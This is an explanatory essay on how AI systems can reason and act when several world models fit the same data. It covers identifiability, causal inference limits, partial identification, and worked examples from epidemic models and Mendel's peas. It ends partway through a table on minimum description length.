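# How AI systems should act when many world models fit the same data

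## What it means for several models to fit the same data

An AI system that plans an action or proposes an explanation for some data relies on a model of how its surroundings behave. Often several models fit the same data about equally well, which philosophers of science call underdetermination. This does little harm when the models predict the same results for every action the system might take. It matters when they fit all the observations so far but predict different results for an action, because the system then has to act, or advise someone who acts, without knowing which model is right.

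Scientists have long faced the problem that several models can fit the same data. It has become a problem for AI because researchers increasingly use machine-learning systems, especially large language models, to produce hypotheses and explanations from observational data, as McCormick (2026) notes in *Position*. McCormick worries that these systems tend to give one fluent explanation when the data allow many.

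### The basic terms

A world model is a representation that predicts observations, including those that would follow from an action. It can be a pair of equations, a weather simulator or a neural network trained on video. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) says that there is no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is, but that a useful one must predict both how observations go together and how the environment changes under intervention.

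An intervention is an action that changes part of a system from outside, rather than just observing it. A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. A model that has learned only the correlation will predict well as long as people just read the barometer. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of models for robots, similarly argues that generated video can look right without establishing that the model has captured what the robot's own movements do.

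Two world models can match in every prediction anyone has checked and still differ in mechanism. The mechanism is the part of a world model that describes how the system produces its outcomes and how it responds when somebody changes it. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) uses an account from the philosophy of science in which a mechanism consists of entities and the activities through which they change. In an epidemic, the entities are people who can catch the disease, people who have it and people who have recovered, and the activities are infection and recovery.

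Someone with several candidate models can give each a probability. The prior is the probability before taking the data into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. What connects them is the likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data that actually came in. For two models, A and B, Bayes' rule is simplest as a statement about odds:

posterior odds of A to B = (likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B) × prior odds of A to B

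The data enter only through the ratio of likelihoods. If that ratio is 1, the odds do not move.

Bayes' rule compares the candidate models with one another, so their posterior probabilities add up to one even if none of them is true. A candidate set that does not contain the true model is misspecified. Statisticians often call this the M-open case, a term from José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's 1994 classification. According to *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019), Bernardo and Smith used "M-open" only when nobody can write down the true model, and "M-complete" when a true model exists but is not among the candidates.

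A question is identifiable when all models compatible with unlimited data of a given kind, and with the stated assumptions, imply the same answer. It is partially identified when those models leave a range or set of possible answers. McCormick defines both terms in nearly the same way for questions about mechanisms. Both are defined relative to a question because an agent can be unable to tell which model is true and still know what to do, if the same action is best under every compatible model.

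### Three ways in which evidence falls short

Sometimes several models fit the same data because there is too little of it so far. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, a person spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but it leaves open one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and so on. The encyclopedia calls such a tie transient because another observation may end it.

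Other models stay tied however much data of the same kind is collected. Models are observationally equivalent when every possible observation of a stated kind has the same probability under each of them. McCormick gives an example based on Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed plants that had round yellow peas with plants that had wrinkled green ones, and then crossed the offspring with each other. The peas of the next generation fall into four types in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel explained this by two hereditary factors that pass on independently, each with a dominant form. McCormick's deliberately silly rival leaves out inheritance and treats shape and colour as two weighted coin flips, each of which gives the dominant trait with probability 3/4. Since 3/4 × 3/4 is 9/16, 3/4 × 1/4 is 3/16 and 1/4 × 1/4 is 1/16, the rival gives exactly the same proportions, and more peas from the same cross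 would not help to tell the two models apart. Crossing one of the hybrid plants with a wrinkled green one would, because Mendel's rule then predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the coin flips still predict 9:3:3:1.

Nineteenth-century physicians who blamed epidemics on bad air had evidence for their view. Stench, damp and sewage predicted disease, and cleaning up often improved health. Germs explain those patterns equally well, because people were exposed to microbes in the same foul places. More cases recorded in the same way might not have settled the question. According to McCormick, new kinds of evidence settled it, including laboratory cultures, experimental inoculation and comparisons between households with different water sources.

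The phrase "of a stated kind" is therefore important in the definition of equivalence. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that two theories that look equivalent today may not stay so, since new instruments and background knowledge change what people can observe. Some equivalences look more durable. For example, Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole stands still or drifts at a constant speed. An agent can ignore this equivalence because both versions predict the same observable result for every possible action. The dangerous pairs make the same predictions under passive observation but different predictions under intervention. There are theorems about which equivalent models more data will distinguish.

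Pierre Duhem, a French physicist of the early twentieth century, pointed out that no hypothesis in physics yields a prediction by itself. A physicist who derives a prediction also relies on background theory and on assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. A wrong prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of these other assumptions is false, but not which. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, and it is now called the Duhem–Quine thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, and in 1846 found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they tried the same repair and postulated a planet called Vulcan, but no such planet existed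 and Newton's theory was wrong. Laudan objected that people draw too much from the thesis, since being able to rescue any hypothesis by changing something else does not make every rescue reasonable. That is fair, but it would not have helped astronomers much with Mercury, because they had good reason to try a repair that had just worked for Uranus.

### An epidemic in its early phase

The first weeks of an epidemic, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used as an illustration, make a small enough example to work through in full. The standard model divides a population into three shares: s, the people still susceptible; i, the people infectious now; and the rest, who have recovered and are immune. It needs two numbers. The contact rate b is the number of people an infectious person would infect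 per day if everyone else were susceptible. The recovery rate g is the fraction of infectious people who recover per day, so that an infection lasts 1/g days on average. The shares then change at these rates:

change in s per day = − b·s·i

change in i per day = b·s·i − g·i

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second line becomes (b − g)·i. Infections therefore grow exponentially at rate b − g. Suppose health officials see cases growing at 0.2 a day, doubling about every three and a half days. Model A, with b = 0.3 and g = 0.1, and Model B, with b = 0.6 and g = 0.4, both fit.

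The number of cases doesn't help either, because nobody knows how many people were infectious at the start. Under B, the same number of infectious people produces twice as many new infections a day, but a smaller starting number would give the same case counts. *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections* (2020) finds that the early curve determines only the difference between the two rates. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) shows that recorded cases grow at b − g even if testing misses most cases, as long as it catches a constant share of them.

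The later course of the epidemic depends on the ratio of the two rates. Write R = b/g, the number of people one infectious person infects over the whole illness while everyone else is susceptible. R is 3 under Model A and 1.5 under Model B. To find the peak, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time:

change in i per unit change in s = −1 + 1/(R·s)

Adding this up from the start, where s is about 1 and i about 0, gives

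i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R

Infections stop growing when b·s = g, that is, when s has fallen to 1/R. Putting 1/R in place of s gives the largest share of the population that is infectious at one time:

peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

*The SIR model of an epidemic* (2021) derives the same result. At the peak, about 30% of the population is infectious under A (R = 3) and about 6% under B (R = 1.5). In a city of a million people, that is 300,000 infectious at once under A and 63,000 under B, even though both models fit the same early case record. By the end, about 94% of the population has had the disease under A and about 58% under B.

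Many quick, small generations of infection can produce the same daily growth as a few slow, large ones. Under A, a person stays infectious for ten days and infects three others, while under B, a person stays infectious for two and a half days and infects one and a half others on average.

If the officials intervene by halving contacts, b halves and g stays the same. Under A, growth falls from 0.2 to 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05 a day, so cases still double every two weeks. Under B, growth falls to 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 a day, so cases halve every week.

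| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Contact rate b, per day | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Recovery rate g, per day | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average infectious period | 10 days | 2.5 days |
| Early growth, per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R = b/g | 3 | 1.5 |
| Peak share infectious | about 30% | about 6% |
| Growth after halving contacts, per day | 0.05 | −0.1 |

The response to a closure may show which model is right, but Duhem's point applies because each model's prediction also depends on how much contacts fell. Suppose growth after the closure is 0.05 a day. A predicts this if contacts halved, and B predicts it if they fell by only a quarter, since 0.45 − 0.4 is also 0.05. Both models still fit unless someone has measured contacts separately.

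People can catch Ebola from the living and from the bodies of the dead. In *Post-death Transmission of Ebola*, Weitz and Dushoff (2014) fitted models with different mixtures of the two routes to case counts from the 2014 epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. In each country, several mixtures fitted the early data equally well. The mixture matters for policy because safe burials can prevent only the infections that come from the dead. Contact tracing, a different kind of data, narrowed the range. Of 701 patients, 67 reported contact with someone who had died of the disease but with no living case, and another 148 reported contact with both. These figures fit a share of roughly 10% to 30% of infections from the dead, so it was partially identified. The models did agree that ignoring transmission from the dead tends to make the estimate of the reproduction number, R, too low.

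### How long the tie lasts

Models A and B both fit because there is too little data so far. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) confirms that, in the ideal case, a curve of new infections determines both rates. In practice, the models can be told apart only after the susceptible share of the population, s, has fallen substantially. Growth at any moment is b·s − g, and a fall in s slows B more than A. When 1% of the population has caught the disease, A is growing at 0.197 a day and B at 0.194, a difference too small to detect through the ordinary noise in daily reports. At 10%, the rates are 0.17 and 0.14, which officials could perhaps tell apart. Starting from one infection per 100,000 people, it takes about five weeks to reach 1% and less than two more weeks to reach 10%.

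Studies of estimation on this type of model find the same order. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) shows that the range of plausible growth rates narrows almost at once, while the range of plausible recovery rates narrows only gradually, during the decline. In the simulations of *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026), the contact rate can be estimated well from early growth if the recovery rate is already known, and much less well if both have to be estimated. When the simulated records were short and noisy, some confidence intervals missed the true value even though they were fairly narrow.

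As with Mendel's second cross, measuring something else can distinguish the models faster than collecting more of the same data. Testing a few dozen patients daily until they stop shedding the virus would show whether people stay infectious for ten days or for two and a half. This suggests that the difference between having too little data so far and having a kind of data that can never distinguish the models matters less to an agent than it seems to. If the agent has to decide in week four, it has only the early case counts, and the models might as well be observationally equivalent.

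### The decision

Suppose the officials have two options in week four. A partial closure halves contacts. A full closure stops the epidemic under either model but does more harm in other ways. The losses below are invented, in arbitrary units, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Loss if A is true | Loss if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Partial closure | 100 | 10 |
| Full closure | 40 | 40 |

If A is true, full closure is better, at 40 against 100. If B is true, partial closure is better, at 10 against 40. The officials can't use the early case counts to determine which model is true. Both models predict growth of 0.2 a day, so they give those counts the same likelihood, apart from negligible differences. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. An official who began by thinking B four times as probable as A, perhaps because related viruses have short infectious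 periods, will still think so after ten or thirty days of counts. If a program then reports posterior probabilities of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, these are the same probabilities the official started with.

The counts rule out every pair of b and g whose difference is not close to 0.2. They also show that b is at least about 0.2, because a recovery rate cannot be negative. But the remaining pairs keep the relative weights that the prior gave them. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) states the general rule that, given the quantities the data can determine, beliefs about the rest have the same distribution after the data as before. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes this as a drawback of using Bayesian methods on such models. The calculation always returns an answer, even though the data have added no information about some quantities.

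Both candidates are also surely false in detail. Real people meet in households and workplaces and change their habits when they hear of an outbreak, whereas the equations assume that everyone mixes evenly. The set containing only A and B is therefore misspecified, and a third model might fit the early counts just as well but lead to a different recommendation from both.

### Five answers

There are five main answers to the question of what an AI scientist or agent should believe and do in such a position.

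1. Commit to the single best model, by whatever standard of fit, simplicity or prior plausibility one prefers, and act as though it were true.
2. Average over the models, giving each one's predictions a weight equal to its posterior probability, and choose the action with the lowest expected loss.
3. Guard against the worst plausible model, by choosing the action whose largest loss, across all the models that keep more than some stated amount of posterior weight, is as small as possible.
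4. Experiment to separate the models, by looking for an observation or a small intervention about which they disagree, and put off the larger decision until the result is in.
5. Report the surviving models, together with what each implies for the available actions, and leave the choice to people.

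## What data can and cannot settle

An agent considering whether to wait for more data needs to know whether that data could distinguish between its models. A few more weeks of case counts would have shown the health officials which epidemic model was right, but more peas from the same cross would never have distinguished Mendel's rule from the two coin flips. For several large families of models, the agent can use known theorems to determine whether more data would help.

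### Identifiable models and identifiable questions

Write D(M) for the probabilities that a model M gives to all possible observations of some stated kind. Unlimited data of that kind would reveal D(M) for the true model and nothing beyond it. A family of models is identifiable if no two members share the same D:

if D(M) = D(N), then M = N

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use this condition for neural networks with hidden variables, and they note how rarely such networks meet it. For a single question q to be identifiable, models that share the same D need only agree on its answer:

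if D(M) = D(N), then q(M) = q(N)

Suppose a drug leaves the blood through the kidneys at a rate k and through the liver at a rate l. The concentration then falls in proportion to exp(−(k + l)·t), so the model is not identifiable from blood samples, which determine k + l but not k or l separately. The sum is enough for a doctor to work out when a healthy patient needs the next dose. If it is 0.3 per hour, half the drug is gone after 2.3 hours. But if the patient's kidneys fail, the doctor needs to know l, and the same blood samples are compatible with any l from 0 to 0.3 per hour, and so with any half-life from 2.3 hours upwards.

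### Causal direction

Take two quantities, X and Y, that both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. In one model X causes Y:

Y = 0.8·X + noise, with noise of variance 0.36

In the other, Y causes X:

X = 0.8·Y + noise, with noise of variance 0.36

Suppose that in one model X causes Y. X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y equals 0.8X plus independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 0.36. A second model swaps X and Y, so that Y causes X. In both models, the effect has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, the same as the cause, and the correlation is 0.8. Means, variances and correlations fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two models fit equally well any data collected by observing X and Y without intervening. But if somebody sets X to 2, the first model predicts an average Y of 1.6 and the second predicts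 0.

Gaussian noise is the worst case for inferring causal direction from data. Suppose instead that X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, that the noise is also +1 or −1, and that Y is their sum. When Y is 2, X must be 1, but when Y is 0, X could be either value. An equation that runs from Y to X would therefore need noise whose size depends on Y. If we assume that noise is independent of the cause, we can rule out that equation and infer that X causes Y, but the data cannot fully confirm this assumption.

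With more variables, data can reveal some of the arrows. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and it implies that certain variables are independent once a third is known. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply exactly the same independences. The chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z are Markov equivalent because they all imply that X and Z are independent given Y. The graph X → Y ← Z is not equivalent to these, because its X and Z start out independent and become dependent once Y is known. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are independent, but if a car won't start and its battery is fine, an empty tank becomes more probable. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and agree on every place where arrows from two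 unlinked variables meet. Learning even some of the arrows from data requires assuming that no hidden variable affects several of the measured ones, and that no independence comes from two effects that happen to cancel.

The most general result of this kind is the causal hierarchy theorem. Pearl, a computer scientist, sorted questions into three layers: what one would see, what would happen if one acted, and what would have happened in a particular case if one had acted differently. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that facts from a lower layer almost never determine all the facts of a higher one. "Almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the first layer and the second, because for every causal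 model there is another that makes the same predictions for passive observation but different ones for some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion in different mathematical terms.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a hypothetical drug study. Half the patients took a drug and half did not, and in each group half recovered. In the obvious model, the drug does nothing. In a rival model, there are four equally common types of patient. Two types choose to take the drug, and only one of them recovers. The other two avoid it, and one of these recovers with or without the drug, while the other recovers only with it. Both models produce the same records, with a quarter of the patients in each combination of drug and outcome. But if a doctor gave the drug to everyone, half would recover under the first model and three quarters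 under the second. This recovery rate is written P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), where "do" means that someone has set the value of X from outside.

The amount of missing information can be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, but answering the questions about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the number of variables. This worst-case argument is one reason why training a language model to predict text need not teach it what actions do.

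Causal inference from observations is still possible. The theorem concerns answering all interventional questions at once, using data without assumptions. If part of the causal graph is known, many individual questions become identifiable.

### Ranges instead of answers

Data that do not determine an answer may still narrow the range of possible answers. The economist Charles Manski began developing a method for finding that range, called partial identification, around 1990. Its simplest case requires only counting.

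Another example by Bareinboim and colleagues has convenient numbers. Of 1,000 patients with a disease, 290 took a drug, and 215 of them survived. Of the 710 who did not take it, 227 survived. That is a survival rate of 74% with the drug and 32% without. How many would have survived if all 1,000 had taken it? The 215 survivors would have, and the 75 who took it and died would not. About the other 710 the records contain no information, so the answer lies between 215 and 925. In symbols:

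P(Y = 1, X = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) ≤ P(Y = 1, X = 1) + P(X = 0)

By the same reasoning, between 227 and 517 would have survived if nobody had taken it. Giving the drug to everyone rather than to no one could therefore result in anything from 302 more deaths to 698 more survivors. This range is 1,000 wide, the same as the number of patients. The records show each patient's outcome either with the drug or without it, so without assumptions the range for the effect is always as wide as the population and always includes zero.

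In the model that produced these figures, 250 patients would survive if everyone took the drug and 400 if nobody did, so the drug kills more people than it saves. The raw comparison makes the drug look beneficial because doctors mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, and in this invented population only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure.

Assumptions narrow the range, but false ones can exclude the truth. An analyst who assumes that the drug never harms anybody gets a range of 0 to 698 extra survivors, which misses the true number. An analyst who knows that doctors prescribe the drug based on blood pressure alone can do much better. Among patients who took the drug, everyone with high blood pressure survived, as did 1.6% of the rest. High blood pressure affects 23.75% of the population, so if everyone took the drug, the survival rate would be 0.2375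 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016, or 25%, which is the true rate. Recording blood pressure and knowing how doctors prescribe made the question identifiable without adding any patients.

A range can also be enough to make a decision. If a trial had shown that a second drug saves 95% of patients, the doctors could choose it over giving everyone the first drug, which can save at most 92.5%.

### Causes that nobody measured

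All this assumes that the variables are already given. In science the raw data are often images, sequences or sensor readings, and Posner and colleagues point out that finding the right variables is then a large part of the discovery. The question becomes whether data can determine hidden causes.

Independent component analysis recovers independent hidden sources from recordings that mix them, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. If each recording is a weighted sum of the sources and at most one source is Gaussian, the recordings determine the sources up to their order and volume. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that the solution is no longer unique if the mixing can be any smooth reversible function.

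Khemakhem and colleagues explain the reason with a rotation. Suppose that photographs vary with two hidden factors, lighting (z₁) and pose (z₂), which are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. Now define two new factors:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The factors w₁ and w₂ are also independent and Gaussian with variance 1. A network that converts them back into lighting and pose and then draws the picture will produce the same pictures with the same probabilities as the original. But each of its factors mixes lighting and pose, so increasing w₁ alone changes both. The same method works for non-Gaussian factors if we stretch each one until it is Gaussian, rotate them, and stretch them back. A flexible network can compensate for the stretching, but a weighted sum can't, which is why the linear problem has a solution and the nonlinear one does not.

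In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a general impossibility result about disentanglement, the attempt to train a network so that each of its internal variables corresponds to one real factor. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many other sets have the same distribution, even though each of their factors depends on all the original ones. The data therefore cannot distinguish the right set from the others. As McCormick summarises the result, a network needs built-in assumptions or some supervision to find it.

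One additional measurement can help a good deal. Suppose each photograph is labeled indoors or outdoors, and that lighting has a variance of 1 indoors and 4 outdoors, while pose varies equally in both places. Indoors, w₁ and w₂ are uncorrelated as before. Outdoors, their correlation is 0.6 because both contain the same large variation in lighting. If the factors must be independent in each place, w₁ and w₂ are ruled out. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that with enough variation of this kind, the data determine the hidden factors, often except for only their order and the scale of each one. The extra variable can be a label, a time or almost anything else that changes the factors' distributions. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner had already proved a similar result in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018). Their method trains a classifier to distinguish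 real pairs of data and label from pairs with shuffled labels.

The guarantee requires the factors to be independent within each setting. It would not hold if photographers asked for different poses in bright sun, because pose would then depend on lighting. Hidden causes in nature are often related in this way.

McCormick's first two propositions describe an ambiguity that remains even in a very favourable case. He assumes that each group of measurements, X, depends on its own hidden driver, S, through a reversible function, X = f(S). The first proposition says that any other account of this form differs only by a reversible relabelling g of each driver, and possibly by the order of the drivers:

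S′ = g(S) and X = f(g⁻¹(S′))

Second, noise does not remove the ambiguity. If K(x | s) is the probability of measuring x when the driver is s, then the relabelled driver s′ = g(s) fits equally well with K′(x | s′) = K(x | g⁻¹(s′)). So a model that uses the number of bacteria in drinking water and one that uses its logarithm can fit the same illness records.

Both models give the same prediction for an action described in observable terms, such as boiling the water. They differ on claims about the hidden scale itself, such as that two exposures add up or that halving the driver halves the harm. The propositions show that measurements do not determine how a mechanism is described. This is weaker than showing that measurements leave the mechanism's consequences open.

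### Equations with hard-to-find parameters

For equations that describe change over time, modellers distinguish two reasons a parameter may stay unknown. A parameter is structurally non-identifiable if even perfect, continuous measurements of the chosen quantities would not determine it, as with the kidney and liver rates when the doctor measures only blood. More or better blood samples will never separate the two rates, but measuring the drug in urine will. A parameter is practically non-identifiable if perfect measurements would determine it but realistic ones leave a wide range of possible values, as the early case counts did for the epidemic's contact and recovery rates. More or better measurements of the same quantities can narrow that range.

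Practical non-identifiability often affects some combinations of parameters far more than others. Suppose a tissue holds a tracer in two types of cell, half in each, and that the tracer drains from them at rates a and b. The share left at time t is

(exp(−a·t) + exp(−b·t))/2

If both rates start at 1, raising both to 1.1 lowers the curve by as much as 3.5% of the starting amount, while moving them apart, to 0.9 and 1.1, changes it by at most 0.27%. Random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of measurements, so detecting the second change takes roughly 170 times as many measurements as the first. Physicists call the average of the two rates a stiff direction and the difference between them a sloppy one.

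In 2007, Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues examined seventeen published systems biology models and found this pattern in every one, with sensitivities spread over many powers of ten. They concluded that fitting such a model even to large amounts of ideal data will often leave many parameters poorly determined. They added that the fitted model may still predict well, because the parameter combinations that the data leave open hardly affect the prediction. They advised modellers to concentrate on predictions rather than parameters.

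That advice is sound for predictions that resemble the data but risky for interventions. If a treatment destroys the second type of cell, the remaining tracer drains only at rate a. After five units of time, the model with a = 0.9 predicts 65% more tracer in the surviving cells than the model with a = 1, although the two were almost indistinguishable before the treatment.

### The error that more data cannot reduce

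What happens to a system that gives a single answer anyway? McCormick's third proposition is about a question to which two compatible mechanisms, M₁ and M₂, give different answers. Any rule for turning data into one answer then has a worst-case probability of error of at least one half:

max over M₁ and M₂ of P(answer ≠ q(M)) ≥ 1/2

Any given dataset is as likely under M₁ as under M₂, so the rule gives each answer with the same probability whichever mechanism is true. If it gives M₁'s answer with probability p, it gives M₂'s with probability at most 1 − p. It is therefore wrong with probability 1 − p if M₁ is true and at least p if M₂ is true, so its worst-case error is at least 50%. This bound holds for any number of observations. By the same argument, the worst-case error is at least 90% for ten such mechanisms with ten different answers.

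This bound describes the worst case, and McCormick calls the proposition illustrative. Someone with prior odds of four to one, like the official in the epidemic, can expect to be right 80% of the time if those odds are sound. The bound does not apply to a system that answers with a set of possibilities.

A related theorem covers many interventions at once. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, measure a model's error as the share of permitted interventions whose outcome it gets wrong. They prove that for any way of learning from observations,

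worst-case expected error ≥ ½ × the largest disagreement between two models that fit

If two models fit the data perfectly but disagree about 60% of the interventions, no method that learns only from those data can guarantee an error below 30%. More data of the same kind can lower this minimum as long as they keep revealing rare combinations of circumstances, but they cannot lower it for combinations that occur only when someone creates them.

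Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink was correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same type. The researchers then edited individual digits. The networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes on 26% of the edits, and from labels based on hue just as often. The usual test of a network, its score on held-out data, did not reveal this because the held-out pictures had the same correlation between hue and size.

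### Sixty networks and Mendel's peas

McCormick's simulation with Mendel's peas shows the effect of changing the kind of data. The question was what offspring to expect when a round yellow hybrid is crossed with a wrinkled green plant, the cross that distinguishes Mendel's rule from the coin flips. In the first condition, he trained 60 small neural networks on 6,000 simulated offspring of hybrids crossed with each other, with no record of the type of cross. The networks differed only in their random starting points and the randomness of training. In the second condition, he trained another 60 networks on 1,200 labelled offspring from each of four types of cross, including the one in question.

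McCormick measured disagreement by adding up the distances between each network's four predicted probabilities and the group's average prediction, then averaging these totals over the networks. A score of zero would mean that all the networks agreed.

| | Hybrid crosses only, no labels | Four labelled crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among all 60 networks | 0.189 | 0.095 |
| Disagreement among the near-optimal networks | 0.095 | 0.029 |

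A network is "near-optimal" if its loss on held-out data was within 0.01 of the best in its condition, so the disagreement in the first column does not come from a few badly trained networks.

The improvement is real but unsurprising, since the second group had seen examples of the cross it had to predict. The first group had only seen offspring of two round yellow parents and had no basis for predicting what a wrinkled green parent would contribute. Labels and new crosses were also introduced together, so the simulation can't show how much each helped.

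The networks' predictions are more worrying than their disagreement. The near-optimal networks in the second condition gave each type an average probability between 0.24 and 0.26, close to the 1/4 that Mendel's rule predicts. Those in the first condition gave nearly half the probability to round yellow peas. Their average prediction was off by about 0.5, roughly five times their disagreement of 0.095 on the same scale. Anyone who used this disagreement to measure uncertainty would have been badly overconfident.

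### What a robust agent must have learned

The theorems so far start from data and establish what a learner can infer. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, started instead from an agent's performance. They proved that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

An example shows how. An agent has to guess whether Y will be 1 and earns a point if it is right. In past data, X was 1 half the time. Y was 1 in 80% of the cases with X = 1 and in 40% of those with X = 0, so in 60% overall. An experimenter now announces a lottery. With probability p she will set X to 1, and otherwise she will set Y to 0. The agent should guess that Y will be 1 if

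p × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) > 1/2

If X causes Y, the second factor is 0.8, and the agent should switch its guess when p passes 0.625. If Y causes X, setting X has no effect on Y, so the factor is 0.6 and the agent should switch at about 0.83. An agent that guesses well for every p must switch at one of these two points, so an observer can infer the causal direction from where it switches. Richens and Everitt's proof uses lotteries like this one to recover the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the agent's score. According to an Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, the intuition is that the agent has to know how the immediate causes of its score operate, then how the causes of those causes operate, and so on.

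The result requires strong assumptions. The agent has to do well after every local intervention on every variable in the environment, and after every random mixture of such interventions. An intervention is local if it changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for instance by fixing its value. The best decision has to depend on how the environment behaves, but the agent's decision must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers diagnosis and classification but not driving a car. The theorem holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a variable can matter without ever changing the best decision. The agent may be told which change has taken place, which strengthens the conclusion because it makes the agent's task easier.

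An approximate causal model can be recovered even from an agent that performs imperfectly. If the agent's average score falls slightly short of the best possible, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may lack some weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

The causal hierarchy theorem still applies here. Richens and Everitt themselves say that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data and built-in assumptions do not determine. Together, the two theorems imply that, without further assumptions, no amount of passive data from a single setting can guarantee an agent that is robust to all these changes.

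Later work has relaxed several assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment, such as a robot in a factory. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced robustness to change with competence at many goals. Their agent sees the full state of a finite environment with fixed rules, in which it can get from any state to any other. If it achieves goals of up to n successive steps with a probability no more than a fraction δ below the best possible, its choices reveal the probability P of each transition from one state to another with an error of at most

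√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.24 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps and 0.07 if it can handle goals of 101. An agent that is competent only at goals it can reach in a single step need not have a world model. The bound is loose for rare events. With 101 steps and a transition probability of 0.001, the permitted error is almost five times the probability, so a very capable agent could still badly misjudge how often its actions cause a rare accident.

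Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires an agent to perform well only on average over a set of test goals and allows it to choose at random. Under conditions otherwise like those of Richens and colleagues, the agent must still have learned roughly what its actions do. It need not know what would have happened in a particular case if it had acted differently, because even perfect knowledge of the effects of actions does not settle that. The conclusion is weaker when the agent sees only part of the environment's state. The agent must then remember whatever it needs to predict the outcomes that the goals test, but different hidden workings can produce the same behaviour on all of those goals. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

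## The case for committing to the single best model

When more data will not distinguish between the models, or will take too long to arrive, the simplest policy is to pick the best model, act as though it were true, and replace it if it fails. Most engineering works this way. A bridge designer, for example, uses one theory of how steel bends.

Planning with one model takes less computation. An agent that compares 1,000 plans has to run 1,000 simulations with one model and 100,000 with a hundred. One model is also easier to inspect and refute. If the health officials halve contacts because Model B predicts that cases will then fall, and cases keep rising, they know that either the model or their estimate of contacts is wrong. A forecast that gave both models a substantial probability would have been consistent with either a rise or a fall.

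An agent can wait before committing to one model and can change its choice later. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, describe a scientist who starts with a few hypotheses, collects data, and finds the one that best explains them. Their simulated agents likewise gather evidence before they proceed with one model. On this view, later data will correct a wrong choice.

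### Three ways of choosing

The most direct rule is to choose the model with the highest posterior probability, that is, the largest product of prior and likelihood. This requires a prior, and people may disagree about which one to use.

The second rule, minimum description length, gets its prior from Occam's razor, the old principle of preferring the simpler explanation. If a model gives an observation the probability p, an efficient code based on that model can record the observation in about −log₂ p bits. The rule is to choose the model with the smallest total:

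total length = bits to describe the model + bits to record the data with its help

Mendel's peas make a good test. Suppose 1,600 offspring of hybrids fall into the four types in the exact ratio 9:3:3:1, and a later cross of hybrids with wrinkled green plants gives 400 peas, 100 of each type. The model lengths in this table are invented, and the other values are calculated from the formula.

| | Model | First 1,600 peas | Total so far | Next 400 peas | Final total |
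|---|---|---|---|---|---|
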